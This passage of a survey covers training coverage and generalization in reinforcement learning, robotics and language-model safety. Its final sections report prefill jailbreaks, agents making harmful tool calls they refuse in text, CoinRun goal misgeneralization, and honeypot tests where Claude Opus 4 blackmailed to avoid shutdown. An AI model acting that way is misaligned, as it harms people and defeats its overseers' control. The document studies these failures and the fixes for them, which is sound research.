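| FA-OPD (copying and practice) | 83% | 92% | 94% | 97% |

The copying methods depended heavily on coverage. Diffusion policy gained 36 percentage points between the lowest and highest coverage levels, while FA-OPD gained 14. Practice let the learners visit parts of the maze the expert had not shown, but the expert gave them no further information about what to do there. Practice did not always help. WAIL, another method that practices with a learned reward, succeeded 32% of the time when the demonstrations covered a quarter of the maze and 17% when they covered half.

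Lower coverage also meant fewer demonstrations, so the experiment does not separate the effect of data variety from that of data quantity. The paper's main results for the maze are lower, at 87% for FA-OPD and 56% for diffusion policy, so the trend across coverage levels is more reliable than any single figure.

On another task, a four-legged robot had to walk to a goal along a simple path that the demonstrations fully covered. Practice brought no benefit here, as FA-OPD and diffusion policy both succeeded 82% of the time and flow-matching policy succeeded 83% of the time.

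Wan and colleagues also tested methods on a task where a robot hand turns a block, with more random variation in the starting and goal positions than in the demonstrations. FA-OPD stayed above 95% success with up to 1.5 times the original variation, while the copying methods fell from about 91% to nearly 82% as the variation increased. The learning curves indicate that the methods with practice also trained at the higher levels of variation, so they had probably encountered similar positions themselves, even though the demonstrations had not covered them.

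### Exploring beyond what the task needs

If narrow data cause these failures, an agent that explores more than its training task requires should do better in new states. Jiang and colleagues tested this in 2023 on a five-by-five grid. In training, the agent always started in one corner and had to reach another corner on the same edge. In the test, it started from a third corner. The agent earned 2 points for reaching the goal and lost 0.04 points for every other step.

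The agents stored a separate value for each action in each square instead of using a neural network, so nothing learned about one square could carry over to another by resemblance. One group explored with *ε-greedy*, which takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. The other used an upper confidence bound (UCB), which picks the action with the largest

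Q(s, a) + c × √(log t / N(s, a))

where t is the number of steps so far and N(s, a) counts how often the agent has tried that action in that state. With the best setting, c = 45, the bonus after 1,000 steps is 118 for an action tried once and 12 for one tried 100 times. Both are far larger than the reward of 2, so the agent mostly picks whatever it has tried least.

Each group had 100 runs of 1,000 episodes, and both learned the training task perfectly. From the new corner, the UCB agents reliably found the best path, while the ε-greedy agents varied widely between runs and did much worse, even with ε = 0.9, the best of ten settings. An agent that moves at random 90% of the time will eventually reach most of such a small grid, so whether it has ever visited a state is too weak a measure. It must also return often enough to learn accurate values. In the theory that Jiang and colleagues cite,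 the number of steps needed is inversely proportional to how often the agent tries the rarest state-action pair.

Coverage was not the only factor. Methods that update a whole trajectory at once, including policy gradient, beat ε-greedy agents without exploring more cleverly, because they pass reward information back to rarely visited squares more quickly. UCB still outperformed these methods.

In a second grid, unexpected wind pushed the agent two squares sideways with a probability of 40% during the test. Agents that had explored with UCB coped better, although they had never trained with wind, because they had learned what to do in the squares where it put them.

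### Reachable and unreachable test states

In both of Jiang's grids, the agent could have visited every test state during training. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish such reachable test states from unreachable ones. If the test starts are reachable from the training starts, then every state that can follow them is reachable too. An agent that acts optimally in all reachable states must therefore pass the test, even if it has memorized each state separately and cannot extrapolate. This guarantee does not cover unreachable test states.

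A DQN agent was tested on both cases in a grid of four rooms connected by doorways. It trained from 40 starts, which differed in the agent's position and direction, the goal and the placement of the doorways. One test kept the same 40 layouts but started the agent in new positions and directions, all reachable from the training starts. The other test moved the doorways, creating states the agent could not have reached in training because none of its actions move doorways.

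All agents trained for 500,000 steps and kept all their experience in the buffer. They started by acting randomly and gradually reduced the share of random actions. This reduction took the first 50,000 steps in one group, the full 500,000 in another, and intermediate numbers of steps in three others. Across 100 runs per group, more exploration made the controller optimal in a larger fraction of the reachable states, with little effect on training scores. It also improved scores from reachable test starts and from starts with unfamiliar doorways.

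Longer training could undo some of this. With ordinary sampling from the buffer, test performance started to fall after 500,000 steps, when exploration had ended and routine experience began to dominate the data. A second version of the agent sampled evenly across every state-action pair in its buffer, however often each had occurred. It learned a little more slowly but kept improving over a million steps and ended ahead on both tests. The agent with ordinary sampling, like the agents with small buffers in the icy maze, had collected the relevant data but later trained on too little of it.

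In another experiment, the researchers traced the benefit of wider exploration to the network's early layers. They froze these layers, replaced the later ones, and trained the new layers only on the narrow data that a fully trained agent produces. The network quickly recovered the original agent's test performance, including the advantage from wider exploration. The early layers had evidently learned a description of the state that remained useful in unfamiliar layouts. Exploration also helped Jiang's agents, which had no such layers, so it can help both by supplying information about particular states and by improving the features a network learns.

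### Why apparently irrelevant states can help

In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede and colleagues explain how practice in reachable states can improve behavior in unreachable ones. Their example is a cross-shaped grid with the goal at its center. Each of the four training tasks has a different background color and starts at the end of a different arm. Extra passages connect the ends of neighboring arms.

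Suppose the background is red when the agent starts in the northern arm and has to move down, and blue when it starts in the eastern arm and has to move left. An agent that sees only the best paths meets four combinations of color and arm, and it can choose the right direction from the color alone. A rule based on color is no use in a task with a yellow background.

If the agent also uses the passages between the arms, it meets all 16 combinations. The right action on a red background then depends on the arm, such as down in one and left in another. Color no longer predicts the right action, so the network has to use the agent's position. The 12 extra combinations don't help the agent solve the four training tasks, but they work like *data augmentation*, the common practice of training an image classifier on recolored or rotated copies of the same pictures. Each set of states that require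 the same action now includes every color, which encourages the network to ignore color.

Explore-Go adds these states by exploring at the beginning of each run. A separate exploration policy, which ignores the reward, first acts for a random number of steps up to a fixed maximum. The main agent then starts from the state reached and trains only on what happens afterward. This suits methods such as PPO, which need data from their current policy and so cannot simply train on a buffer of old experience.

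Across 100 runs in the cross-shaped grid, ordinary PPO did not generalize to a new background color, while PPO with Explore-Go did. Weltevrede and colleagues also report that Explore-Go can improve generalization on Procgen, a set of 16 video games.

The argument applies only to features that vary within the reachable states. If all four tasks had used a red background, no amount of exploration would have taught the agent to ignore color. Unlike adding noise to an expert's actions, this kind of exploration has no competent expert in control, which would matter on a real machine.

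### Exploration bonuses in video games

Procgen generates the levels of its games automatically, so researchers can train an agent on a fixed set and test it on others from the same generator. Jiang and colleagues trained on 200 levels of each game for 25 million steps and tested on the full range of levels, with five runs per game.

Exploration via distributional ensemble (EDE) replaces the count N(s, a) with a measure that works when an agent almost never sees the same image twice. Five small networks share the same early layers, and each predicts a distribution of future reward. The agent receives a bonus for going where their predictions disagree, because it has too little data there. EDE separates this disagreement from the spread of outcomes that more data would not reduce, such as the spread that arises because similar images can come from levels with different rewards. The separation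 matters because adding a bonus for total uncertainty to a standard DQN made it perform worse than with no bonus.

The closest baseline, QR-DQN, also predicts distributions of reward but explores with ε-greedy. EDE's median test score across the games was almost three times QR-DQN's. EDE did at least as well as QR-DQN in 11 of the 16 games and about the same in the others.

The comparison with PPO is more even. EDE had a higher average test score in eight games and a lower one in the other eight. A selection of the scores shows how different these outcomes were:

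| Game | PPO, training levels | PPO, new levels | EDE, training levels | EDE, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 27.5 | 22.1 |
| Dodgeball | 5.3 | 1.6 | 15.9 | 13.3 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 | 24.9 | 46.9 | 49.6 |
| CoinRun | 9.4 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Miner | 11.7 | 8.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

In Bigfish, where the agent is a fish that eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones, EDE scored three times as high as PPO on the training levels and six times as high on new levels. Both methods scored about 5.5 points lower on new levels than on training levels, so most of EDE's improvement on new levels could come from learning the game better rather than from generalizing better. Bigfish was also the only game on which the researchers tuned EDE's settings. In Heist, the two methods did equally well in training, but EDE did worse than PPO on new levels.

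EDE failed differently on Miner and CoinRun, where it scored poorly even on the levels it trained on. Jiang and colleagues note that methods based on Q-values, with or without their bonus, do much worse than policy gradient methods on Miner, Heist and two other games. They attribute this to the long-term planning these games require. The bonus also slows training. With five networks, each step took about 2.5 times as long as with QR-DQN.

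Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that exploration may both speed up learning on the training levels and teach the agent about states that matter only outside those levels. The small grid experiment clearly shows the second effect, because both groups had learned the training task perfectly. The Procgen scores do not separate the two effects.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) also used CoinRun, to test what goal an agent had learned. The agent runs from left to right past obstacles and earns its reward by touching a coin, which in training was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin for the test, the agents still handled the obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This kind of failure, in which an agent's skills carry over to a new situation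 but the goal its designers intended does not, is called *goal misgeneralization*.

Of the simulations in this section, this one comes closest to a safety failure, because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal could do more damage the more capable it is, while an agent that gets lost in a maze just does nothing useful.

Suau and colleagues point out that the experimenters built CoinRun's misleading correlation into the levels, while in their own icy maze the agent's behavior produced it. Exploration can break a correlation that comes from the agent's habits. But no action in CoinRun moves the coin, so the agent could visit every state of every training level without seeing the coin anywhere else. Adding thousands of ordinary levels would not help either, because the coin would be in the same place in all of them.

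The standard test also does not detect the problem. IDAAC, one of the policy gradient methods that Jiang and colleagues compare, scores 9.4 out of 10 on new CoinRun levels. Those levels come from the same generator as the training levels and have the coin at the end, so an agent that learned to get the coin would score the same as one that learned to reach the end.

The direct fix is to include some training levels with a moved coin, but the agent may learn little from them in ordinary training. Suppose the coin is off the agent's route in one of every 100 levels, and the agent always runs past it. The agent still averages 9.9 out of 10, and only those rare levels provide evidence of its mistake.

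*Regret-based level selection* is designed for this situation. The regret of a level is the best possible score minus the score the agent achieved. In the example, it is 0 on the 99 ordinary levels and 10 on the remaining one. A method that chooses levels by regret would keep returning to that level until the agent learned to fetch the coin and the regret fell to 0. However, the method can only choose among levels that the generator can produce. If the coin never moves, an agent that runs to the end has no regret on any level, so regret gives no basis for choosing one level over another.

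The best possible score is usually unknown, so algorithms have to estimate regret. Prioritized level replay, a related early method, trains the agent more often on levels where its reward predictions were far off. In the results that Jiang and colleagues compiled, it had a higher average score than PPO on new levels in 14 of the 16 Procgen games. On CoinRun, it scored 8.8 and PPO scored 8.6, a difference well within the variation between runs. The coin was in its usual place throughout, so we can't tell from these scores which goal the agents had learned.

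## Robots trained in few or many settings

Robotics researchers have also compared narrow and broad training, both on real robots and in simulators realistic enough for controllers to transfer to real robots. Narrow training again leads to memorization, and a wider range of settings usually helps. But human demonstrations can become less consistent as they become more varied, and a robot that practices near failure can break.

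### One racetrack or many

A racing drone has to fly through a series of gates in a fixed order. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, trained controllers for this task in simulation with PPO. Each controller receives the drone's orientation, its velocity and the positions of the next two gates, and sets the thrust and rotation rates. Some controllers trained on a single track, while a "generalist" trained on 96 tracks at once. The test used 40 new tracks with 25 starts on each, and a run succeeded if the drone completed at least one lap without crashing.

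The generalist had a success rate of 69.8%, compared with 0.0% for the single-track controllers. A generalist that received camera images instead of gate positions reached 60.8%, although it still needed measurements of the drone's orientation and velocity. An earlier method that also varied the track layout during training reached 2.4%.

Two further tests suggest that the single-track controllers had memorized one path. In the first, the researchers added a gate on the path that a controller had been trained to fly on a figure-eight track. The drone did not need to change course, but it lost stability and crashed after passing the new gate. The extra gate left the drone in a familiar position but changed the gate positions that the controller received, so its input was new. In the second test, a controller trained on another track flew on a new one. It turned right because its training track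 had begun with a right turn, and it crashed.

When the researchers trained a controller on four tracks in turn, its success on the earlier tracks fell to zero at every switch and never recovered. As in the icy maze, the controller's early experience did not protect it once the training data narrowed.

To find out which parts of training mattered, Green and colleagues used a score that averages 1/(lap time) over the test tracks and counts a failure as zero. Their track generator draws random points, fits a smooth closed curve to them and places gates along the curve, so every track has at least one smooth path through it. Placing the gates at random positions and angles, rather than along a curve, cut the score from 0.165 to 0.081.

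The method also replaces a track when the controller's reward on it stops changing. This serves a similar purpose to regret-based selection but doesn't require knowing the best possible lap time. Replacing tracks this way raised the score by 10% over keeping the same 96 tracks, while replacing them at random lowered it by 3%. Weight decay, a penalty on the size of the network's parameters, may have mattered more, since the reported scores imply a gain of about 50%. Among linear controllers with no penalty on actions, the same kind of penalty favors the one that does not extrapolate, so the theory of those controllers does not explain the benefit here.

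The generalist's laps took 18% longer on average than those of the single-track controllers, ranging from 9% longer on one track to 37% on another. The paper's figure of 14.5% is lower because it expresses the difference as a share of the generalist's own lap times. Further training on a single track removed this difference in less than a quarter of the iterations needed to train a controller from scratch.

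Of the 40 test tracks, 31 came from the generator that also produced the training tracks, so the success rate mostly measures generalization to tracks like those in training. People designed the other nine. The generalist flew a real drone on four of those nine and completed every run, with external cameras tracking the drone's position. Green and colleagues have not yet characterized its performance on other families of tracks, with moving gates, or around new obstacles.

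### Counting environments and objects

Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured how many rooms and objects a robot arm needs to see. People recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers. The researchers trained controllers to copy them and ran more than 15,000 tests on real robots. The score, from 0 to 1, gives credit for each step of a task, such as grasping a bottle, pouring water and putting the bottle down. The results roughly fit a power law:

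1 − score = b × N^(−a)

Here N is the number of training environments, objects or environment-object pairs, and a and b are fitted constants. In the task of placing a computer mouse on its pad, training on 32 pairs gave a score of 0.933, and the fit predicts that 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs. This implies that a is about 0.5, so halving the remaining error takes about four times as many pairs. The fit uses only six data points, and Lin and colleagues did not test the prediction.

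More demonstrations in the same settings soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 environment-object pairs, performance leveled off at 50 demonstrations per pair. Once there were 16 environments, adding objects to each made no difference. For pouring water, *HubEgo-100K* (2026) gives scores, read from the original charts, of 0.14 with one environment, 0.74 with 16, and 0.73 with four objects in each of the 16. Adding environments kept helping up to the 32 tested, though with diminishing returns. Robots trained on 32 pairs, with 50 demonstrations per pair, succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of runs on four tasks in new rooms with new objects.

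The robot data alone would not have been enough. The controllers used a vision network that had already learned from a large collection of images. When the researchers trained the same network from scratch on the robot data, the score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

*π0.5* (2025) describes similar results for a two-armed household robot on wheels. Its developers varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of distinct data samples the same. They tested the robot in mock homes it had not seen, on tasks such as putting dishes in the sink and making a bed. Performance generally improved with more locations, and the model trained on 104 did about as well as one whose training data included the test homes. Both models were also trained on data from other robots and the web. Without that additional data, performance was much worse, even for a model trained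 on the test homes.

Training in more environments does not always help. *MolmoB0T* (2026) studied a robot arm trained entirely in simulation. With the total held at 50,000 demonstrations, using more environments had little effect on how well the arm picked up objects. Adding demonstrations from the same set of environments did help, contrary to what Lin and colleagues found. The paper suggests that variety in shapes and physical interactions matters more for this task, and that the pretrained vision network may already handle different surroundings. Each simulated environment also contained several rooms, so even the smallest number tested may have provided plenty of visual variety.

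The type of variety matters too. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) compared extra training on one object in eight scenes with extra training on eight objects in one scene each. Varying the scenes was better by 6.6 percentage points in unseen scenes, and varying the objects was better by 9.4 points on unseen objects. Extra training on only one or four objects made the robot worse. Handling changes of camera angle took especially broad coverage in *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025), where increasing the number of training environments from 100 to 10,000 raised success from 27% to 43%.

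### Varied states with inconsistent actions

A wider range of demonstrations can hurt if the actions in them become harder to copy. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, separated the two effects with scripted experts in simulation. One expert steered a point around an obstacle, and the other controlled an arm that put a square nut on a peg. Random noise disturbed the system after each action in some recordings and changed the expert's actions in others. Each level of system noise had a corresponding level of action noise that produced the same distribution of states.

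Noise in the system generally improved the imitators until the recorded states became too sparse. Noise in the actions led to substantially worse results than the corresponding noise in the system when there were few demonstrations, but moderately worse results when there were many, because errors in the recorded actions averaged out. Since the coverage of states was the same, the inconsistent actions must explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by recording only the action the expert intended when they add noise.

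Belkhale and colleagues also prove a bound on how far an imitator's states can drift from the expert's in a run of H steps:

drift ≤ (1/H) × the sum over steps t = 0 to H − 1 of (H − t) × (disagreement at step t)

Drift and disagreement are both Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Disagreement compares the imitator's actions with the expert's in the states the imitator visits, so covering more states tightens the bound only if the imitator can still match the expert's actions. In a run of 100 steps, disagreement at the first step counts 100 times as much as at the last.

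Data from human operators support this account less clearly. On the nut task, controllers succeeded 58% of the time when trained on proficient operators' data, but only 2% when trained on data from the worst group, whose runs were more than twice as long. Neither the variety of states nor the study's measure of consistency tracked success, and the worst group's actions scored as the most consistent. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that the measure missed differences in strategy, such as which part of the nut people grasped.

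In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested which kinds of variety in real-robot data help learning and which harm it. They pretrained a model separately on equally large selections from more than a million recorded runs, then trained it further on four test tasks. The average score was 0.33 with data from a random tenth of the settings, 0.36 with data from a tenth of the tasks, chosen for their relevance, and 0.46 with a random tenth of the runs from every task. Differences in human operators' speed, however, made learning harder. Removing these differences while keeping the different paths operators took improved performance by 15%, as much as using 2.5 times the pretraining data.

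### Practicing recovery on real hardware

An operator can demonstrate a task in another kitchen at little risk, but demonstrating or practicing recovery means bringing the robot close to failure. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) describes the conflict between trying a wide range of behaviors to learn a new skill and, for safety, restricting the robot to states that violate no constraint.

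The robots in *ENPIRE* (2026) operate within hard limits on position and movement. Crossing a limit ends the run as a failure and triggers an automatic reset. This protects the equipment, but it ends the recording just where a recovery would begin. If something later pushed such a robot past a limit and the reset did not work, its controller would have no training for that state.

Accidents can supply the missing information, but they can also cause damage. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), an AI agent writes programs for real robots. After one robot swung the rear of its base into a cabinet, the agent checked the area the base would sweep in every later movement.

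Thananjeyan and colleagues instead divide the work between two controllers. One learns the task, and the other takes over when a constraint violation is likely. A third network estimates the risk of each proposed action:

risk = c + (1 − c) × g × (expected risk at the next step)

Here c is 1 if the current state violates a constraint and 0 otherwise, and g is a discount factor. If g is 0.9 and an action is certain to lead to a collision three steps later, its risk is 0.9³, or about 0.73. When the risk exceeds a chosen threshold, the recovery controller acts instead.

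The risk network needs examples of failure before the robot starts learning the task. For the navigation tasks, the researchers collected these by directing the robot toward the nearest obstacle, so training still covered dangerous states, but under supervision. The method achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method in simulation, and three times as many on a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles. It did much worse without the earlier examples of failure. In most tasks, the recovery controller was already active when violations happened, which means the risk network had detected the danger but the controller failed to prevent the violation.

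Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, also activate recovery when the risk network has too little evidence to judge an action. This gives the robot a deliberate default behavior in unfamiliar states. They trained the recovery controller on human demonstrations that began near failure, because letting it learn there by trial and error could damage the robot. They tested the method on a real arm that plugs a USB connector into a slot, with three training sessions of three hours per method:

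| Method | Success after training | Unsafe events per training session |
|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism (SERL) | 71% | 56 |
| Penalty for violations (SAC-C) | 70% | 37 |
| Recovery based on risk alone | 66% | 32 |
| Recovery based on risk or uncertainty (SEVI) | 83% | 15 |

Both recovery methods had fewer unsafe events than the other two methods, but only the one that also responds to uncertainty ended with a higher success rate. Recovery based on risk alone ended with slightly lower success than no safety mechanism. The risk network also detected a smaller share of unsafe runs, 57% instead of 82%, when there were unfamiliar objects nearby and the cables were laid out differently. Handing over control in an unfamiliar state helps only if the recovery controller, which also learned from limited data, can cope there. Shithil and Liu state that their method cannot guarantee zero violations.

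### Randomized simulation

A simulated robot can fail as often as necessary, but its simulator never matches the real world exactly. *Domain randomization* varies the simulator's settings during training so that the controller does not depend on any one combination of them. Varying friction or mass adds environment coverage. If the real robot's friction lies within the training range, the simulator does not have to match it exactly.

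*MolmoB0T* randomized lighting, textures, camera positions, friction, inertia and joint damping in simulation. It also added noise to the actions of scripted experts and gave extra weight to retries after failed grasps, so the data included recoveries. Without any training on real robots, its policy succeeded in 79.2% of 120 real pick-and-place trials, compared with 39.2% for π0.5, which was trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data. This shows that simulated coverage can transfer to real robots, but not how much of the gain came from randomized physics, because the models also differed in architecture and in the rest of their training data.

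The method covers only what the simulator can represent. Its developers limited their tasks to rigid and jointed objects because soft materials and complicated contact are harder to simulate. In a more difficult test, a mobile robot opened a real door in two of nine trials, although hardware faults also interfered.

### Success rates as evidence about safety

How well a success rate measures safety depends on what counts as failure. In drone racing, a run fails if the drone crashes, so the generalist's 69.8% success rate is some evidence about safety. That rate is poor for a machine that a single crash can destroy. In household tasks, a robot can fail harmlessly by leaving a cup where it was, or succeed in putting the cup away after knocking over a glass. The scores for *π0.5* roughly measure the share of steps completed, and the robot runs without a separate system for detecting collisions.

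In the USB experiment, the method without a safety mechanism and the method with a penalty ended with nearly equal success rates, but the first had about 50% more unsafe events during training. Because those events occurred during training, neither measure shows how safe the final controllers were.

Averages can also hide settings where a robot is unreliable. In the water-pouring task, Lin and colleagues report an average success rate of 85% across eight new environments, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points between environments.

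Small tests cannot rule out rare accidents either. The real drone flew six laps on each of four tracks without a crash. Even if those 24 laps were independent, a true crash rate of up to about 12% per lap would be consistent with that result at the 95% confidence level.

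## Language models in situations their safety training left out

Safety training has usually left out states in which a language model has already written part of a harmful answer. A model can practice recovering from these states without damaging anything, whereas a robot can break while practicing recovery from failure. Developers have also trained safe behavior mainly in conversations and then given models tools for taking actions. Both gaps are measurable, and researchers have tried to close them by changing the training data.

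### The middle of a harmful answer

A language model's state is the text so far, which grows one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose a developer trains a model on a dangerous request followed by a 300-token refusal. This covers 300 states, and all but the first include part of the refusal. None contains the request followed by half of a dangerous answer, so this training gives no direct signal about what to write after a partial dangerous answer.

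Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, showed that this gap mattered for the chat models of the time. At each position in a set of harmful answers, they measured how much the predictions of safety-trained chat models differed from those of their base models, which had only been pretrained. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, which means safety training had changed little about the models' predictions deep inside a harmful answer.

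Changing the first few tokens of a response was enough to pass ordinary safety tests. The chat version of Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Starting the base model's answers with a short refusal reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that an answer that begins as a refusal usually continues as one.

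In the extreme case, a model assigns probability 0 to the first token of a harmful answer and probability 1 to every later token, given the ones before it. The whole answer then has probability 0 × 1 = 0, which is a perfect score. But if anything leads the model to write the first token, it will write the rest of the answer too.

Qi and colleagues explain why safety training rarely covers answers that have already begun to comply with a harmful request. People who write example answers do not start helping with a crime and then stop. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model is trained on its own answers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that training could penalize. Policy gradient stalled for the same reason when a linear controller already performed perfectly from the initial state used in training.

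### Recovery examples

The researchers then added the missing states to the training data through *recovery examples*, each consisting of a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. They set k to 0 half the time and otherwise drew it uniformly from 1 to 100. They further trained Llama-2's chat version on recovery examples built from 256 harmful requests, mixed with harmless instructions and the model's own earlier answers to them, which helped preserve its normal behavior.

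To measure the effect, they made the model continue from the opening of a harmful answer and counted how often the result was harmful:

| Harmful tokens already in the answer | Before recovery training | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The model's usefulness barely changed, with its win rate against a reference model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. Recovery training also helped against attacks that do not write part of the answer. When attackers only changed the settings for random sampling, the share of harmful answers to the same 330 requests fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. Against prompts optimized by a computer search, it fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. Such attacks often work by getting the model to begin a harmful answer, which puts it in states that the new examples covered.

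A separate experiment supports the claim that the model's safety depended on its first few tokens. Training the chat model to summarize conversations raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. With an added penalty that mainly limited changes to its predictions for the first five tokens, the same training raised the rate only to 3.2%.

All the depths in the table are within the range the recovery examples covered. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested models with this kind of training at much greater depths. With 500 harmful tokens already in the answer, the models refused to continue in about 40% of cases on average. One of them, Gemma-2-9B, refused 47% to 61% of the time across four sets of requests, compared with at most 1.3% without recovery training. The learned recovery therefore partly extrapolated beyond 100 tokens but weakened with depth.

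The same study found a fix that needs no new training data. Chat models see a special marker at the start of each of their turns, and in ordinary refusal training the refusal always begins right after it. When Zhang and colleagues inserted this marker in the middle of a harmful answer, most well-trained models stopped and refused. Without the marker, Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time at 100 tokens into the answer. With it, the model refused more than 95% of the time, even at 500 tokens. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity at the marker also distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy. The models had information about the harm even in states where they did not refuse, and the marker makes the state resemble the ones in which they had learned to refuse.

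### Why the later tokens learn less

Safety training may change little beyond the opening of a refusal, even though a refusal in the training data is hundreds of tokens long. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain why in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. If the base model already gives each later refusal token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at those positions is smaller than C × √(2ε), where C is a constant that depends on the network. As ε approaches zero, those positions have almost no effect on training.

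With the usual training loss, the training signal on the correct token's score is 1 minus the token's probability. A first token with a probability of 0.01 gets a signal of 0.99, while a later token with a probability of 0.99 gets 0.01. But Lyu and colleagues measured average probabilities of only around 0.5 for later tokens, so the average signal there is still about 0.5. By this arithmetic, predictability can explain why the signal is weaker at those positions, but not why it is nearly absent. Even a strong signal there would mainly teach the model how to continue a refusal it had already begun. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend training models to recover from harmful text at any position in the answer.

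Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, also attribute the problem to weak gradients at later positions. They looked for tokens that the base model gave a higher probability than the safety-trained model did, then trained the safety-trained model to make those tokens less likely in harmful contexts. This reduced attack success rates by 48% to 98%. The contexts came from harmful requests paired with harmful answers, so the method also added states that the earlier safety training had left out.

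How the data are used matters as well as which states they contain. *Direct preference optimization* trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The rejected answers are often harmful, so the model gets a training signal partway through harmful text. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting such data in a planned order made the model suppress harmful text 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20 to 100 as standard training did.

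### From answers to actions

A model that acts through tools encounters states that differ from a conversation in more than position. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that common safety tests reveal little about behavior in such states. In these tests, the model reads a few sentences describing a situation and says what it would do. In one example, the model is a babysitter who can either expose the child to something lethal or keep the child safe and entertained.

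An agent consists of a model and a *scaffold*, the software that passes it information, carries out its commands and stores its notes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young list four differences between such an agent and a model answering a questionnaire:

- **Inputs.** A questionnaire might state that the company will replace the model tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself. An agent would find the first fact in an email, among lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and would have to work out the second.
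- **Outputs.** The questionnaire offers a few answers, while the agent can combine simple commands into plans that nobody listed.
- **Interaction.** The agent sees the results of each action and adapts, so harm can build up over many steps that look innocent individually.
- **Internal processing.** The scaffold prompts the model to plan and gives it a memory.

They argue that safety training has the same weakness, because it mostly compares short text answers that models give to short prompts. Training with one scaffold may not be enough either, since customers can put the model in another. They call their evidence preliminary, and differences between situations do not prove that the model will behave differently.

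Two studies have since measured the difference between what models refuse in text and what they do through tool calls. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models and found that each sometimes refused a harmful request in text while carrying it out with a tool call. They counted 219 such cases even when the models' instructions stressed safety. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared refusals in chat with tool calls on 2,304 prompts. In some settings, models made the unsafe call for up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat.

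The second study also examined the internals of five models and found that, in four of them, the signal associated with refusing was weaker while the model was choosing an action. Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models, and most of those reversals removed the call instead of making it safe. A weakened refusal signal therefore explains only part of the failure.

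### Three explanations for blackmail

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a similar gap in its own training. In 2025 it published *honeypot evaluations*, tests that give a model an opportunity to misbehave and record whether it does. The models acted as agents in fictional companies. In the best-known test, a model reading company email learns that it will soon be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

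Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

1. Training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally encouraged the behavior.
2. Other training, such as training for capabilities, had generalized badly.
3. Safety training had a gap, and in these situations the model reverted to its pretraining prior.

They concluded that the third was largely responsible. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its safety data were conversations without tools, but pretraining had included many stories about AIs that behave badly. In their account, the model treated the test prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it accordingly.

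In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. It still misbehaved often under its own name, so the character it learned in safety training gave only partial protection.

In another experiment, the researchers changed the prior directly by training a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that act well, none of them written to target the honeypots. After ordinary chat training, the model misbehaved significantly less than one trained without the stories. This shows that text resembling pretraining data can change behavior in agentic settings. But the comparison model was not trained on neutral stories instead, so the experiment does not isolate which feature of the stories mattered.

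The researchers also ran reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude model and tracked its behavior. If the training had been encouraging blackmail, the blackmail rate should have risen. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for general readers, reports that the rate fell slightly and leveled off early. This is good evidence against the first explanation. It is weaker evidence about the second, because the run focused on alignment data and would not have revealed a problem in capabilities training.

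Improving the safety data also reduced misbehavior, which Kutasov and colleagues count as further support for the third explanation. But better safety data could reduce misbehavior whatever its cause. Together, the experiments make the gap the most plausible main cause, but they don't rule out a contribution from other training.

### Near-copies of the test and advice to users

To cover the missing situations, the researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios resembling the honeypots. In each, an AI had a strong goal that it could achieve by unethical means, such as sabotaging a competitor. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not take the opportunity, then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them.

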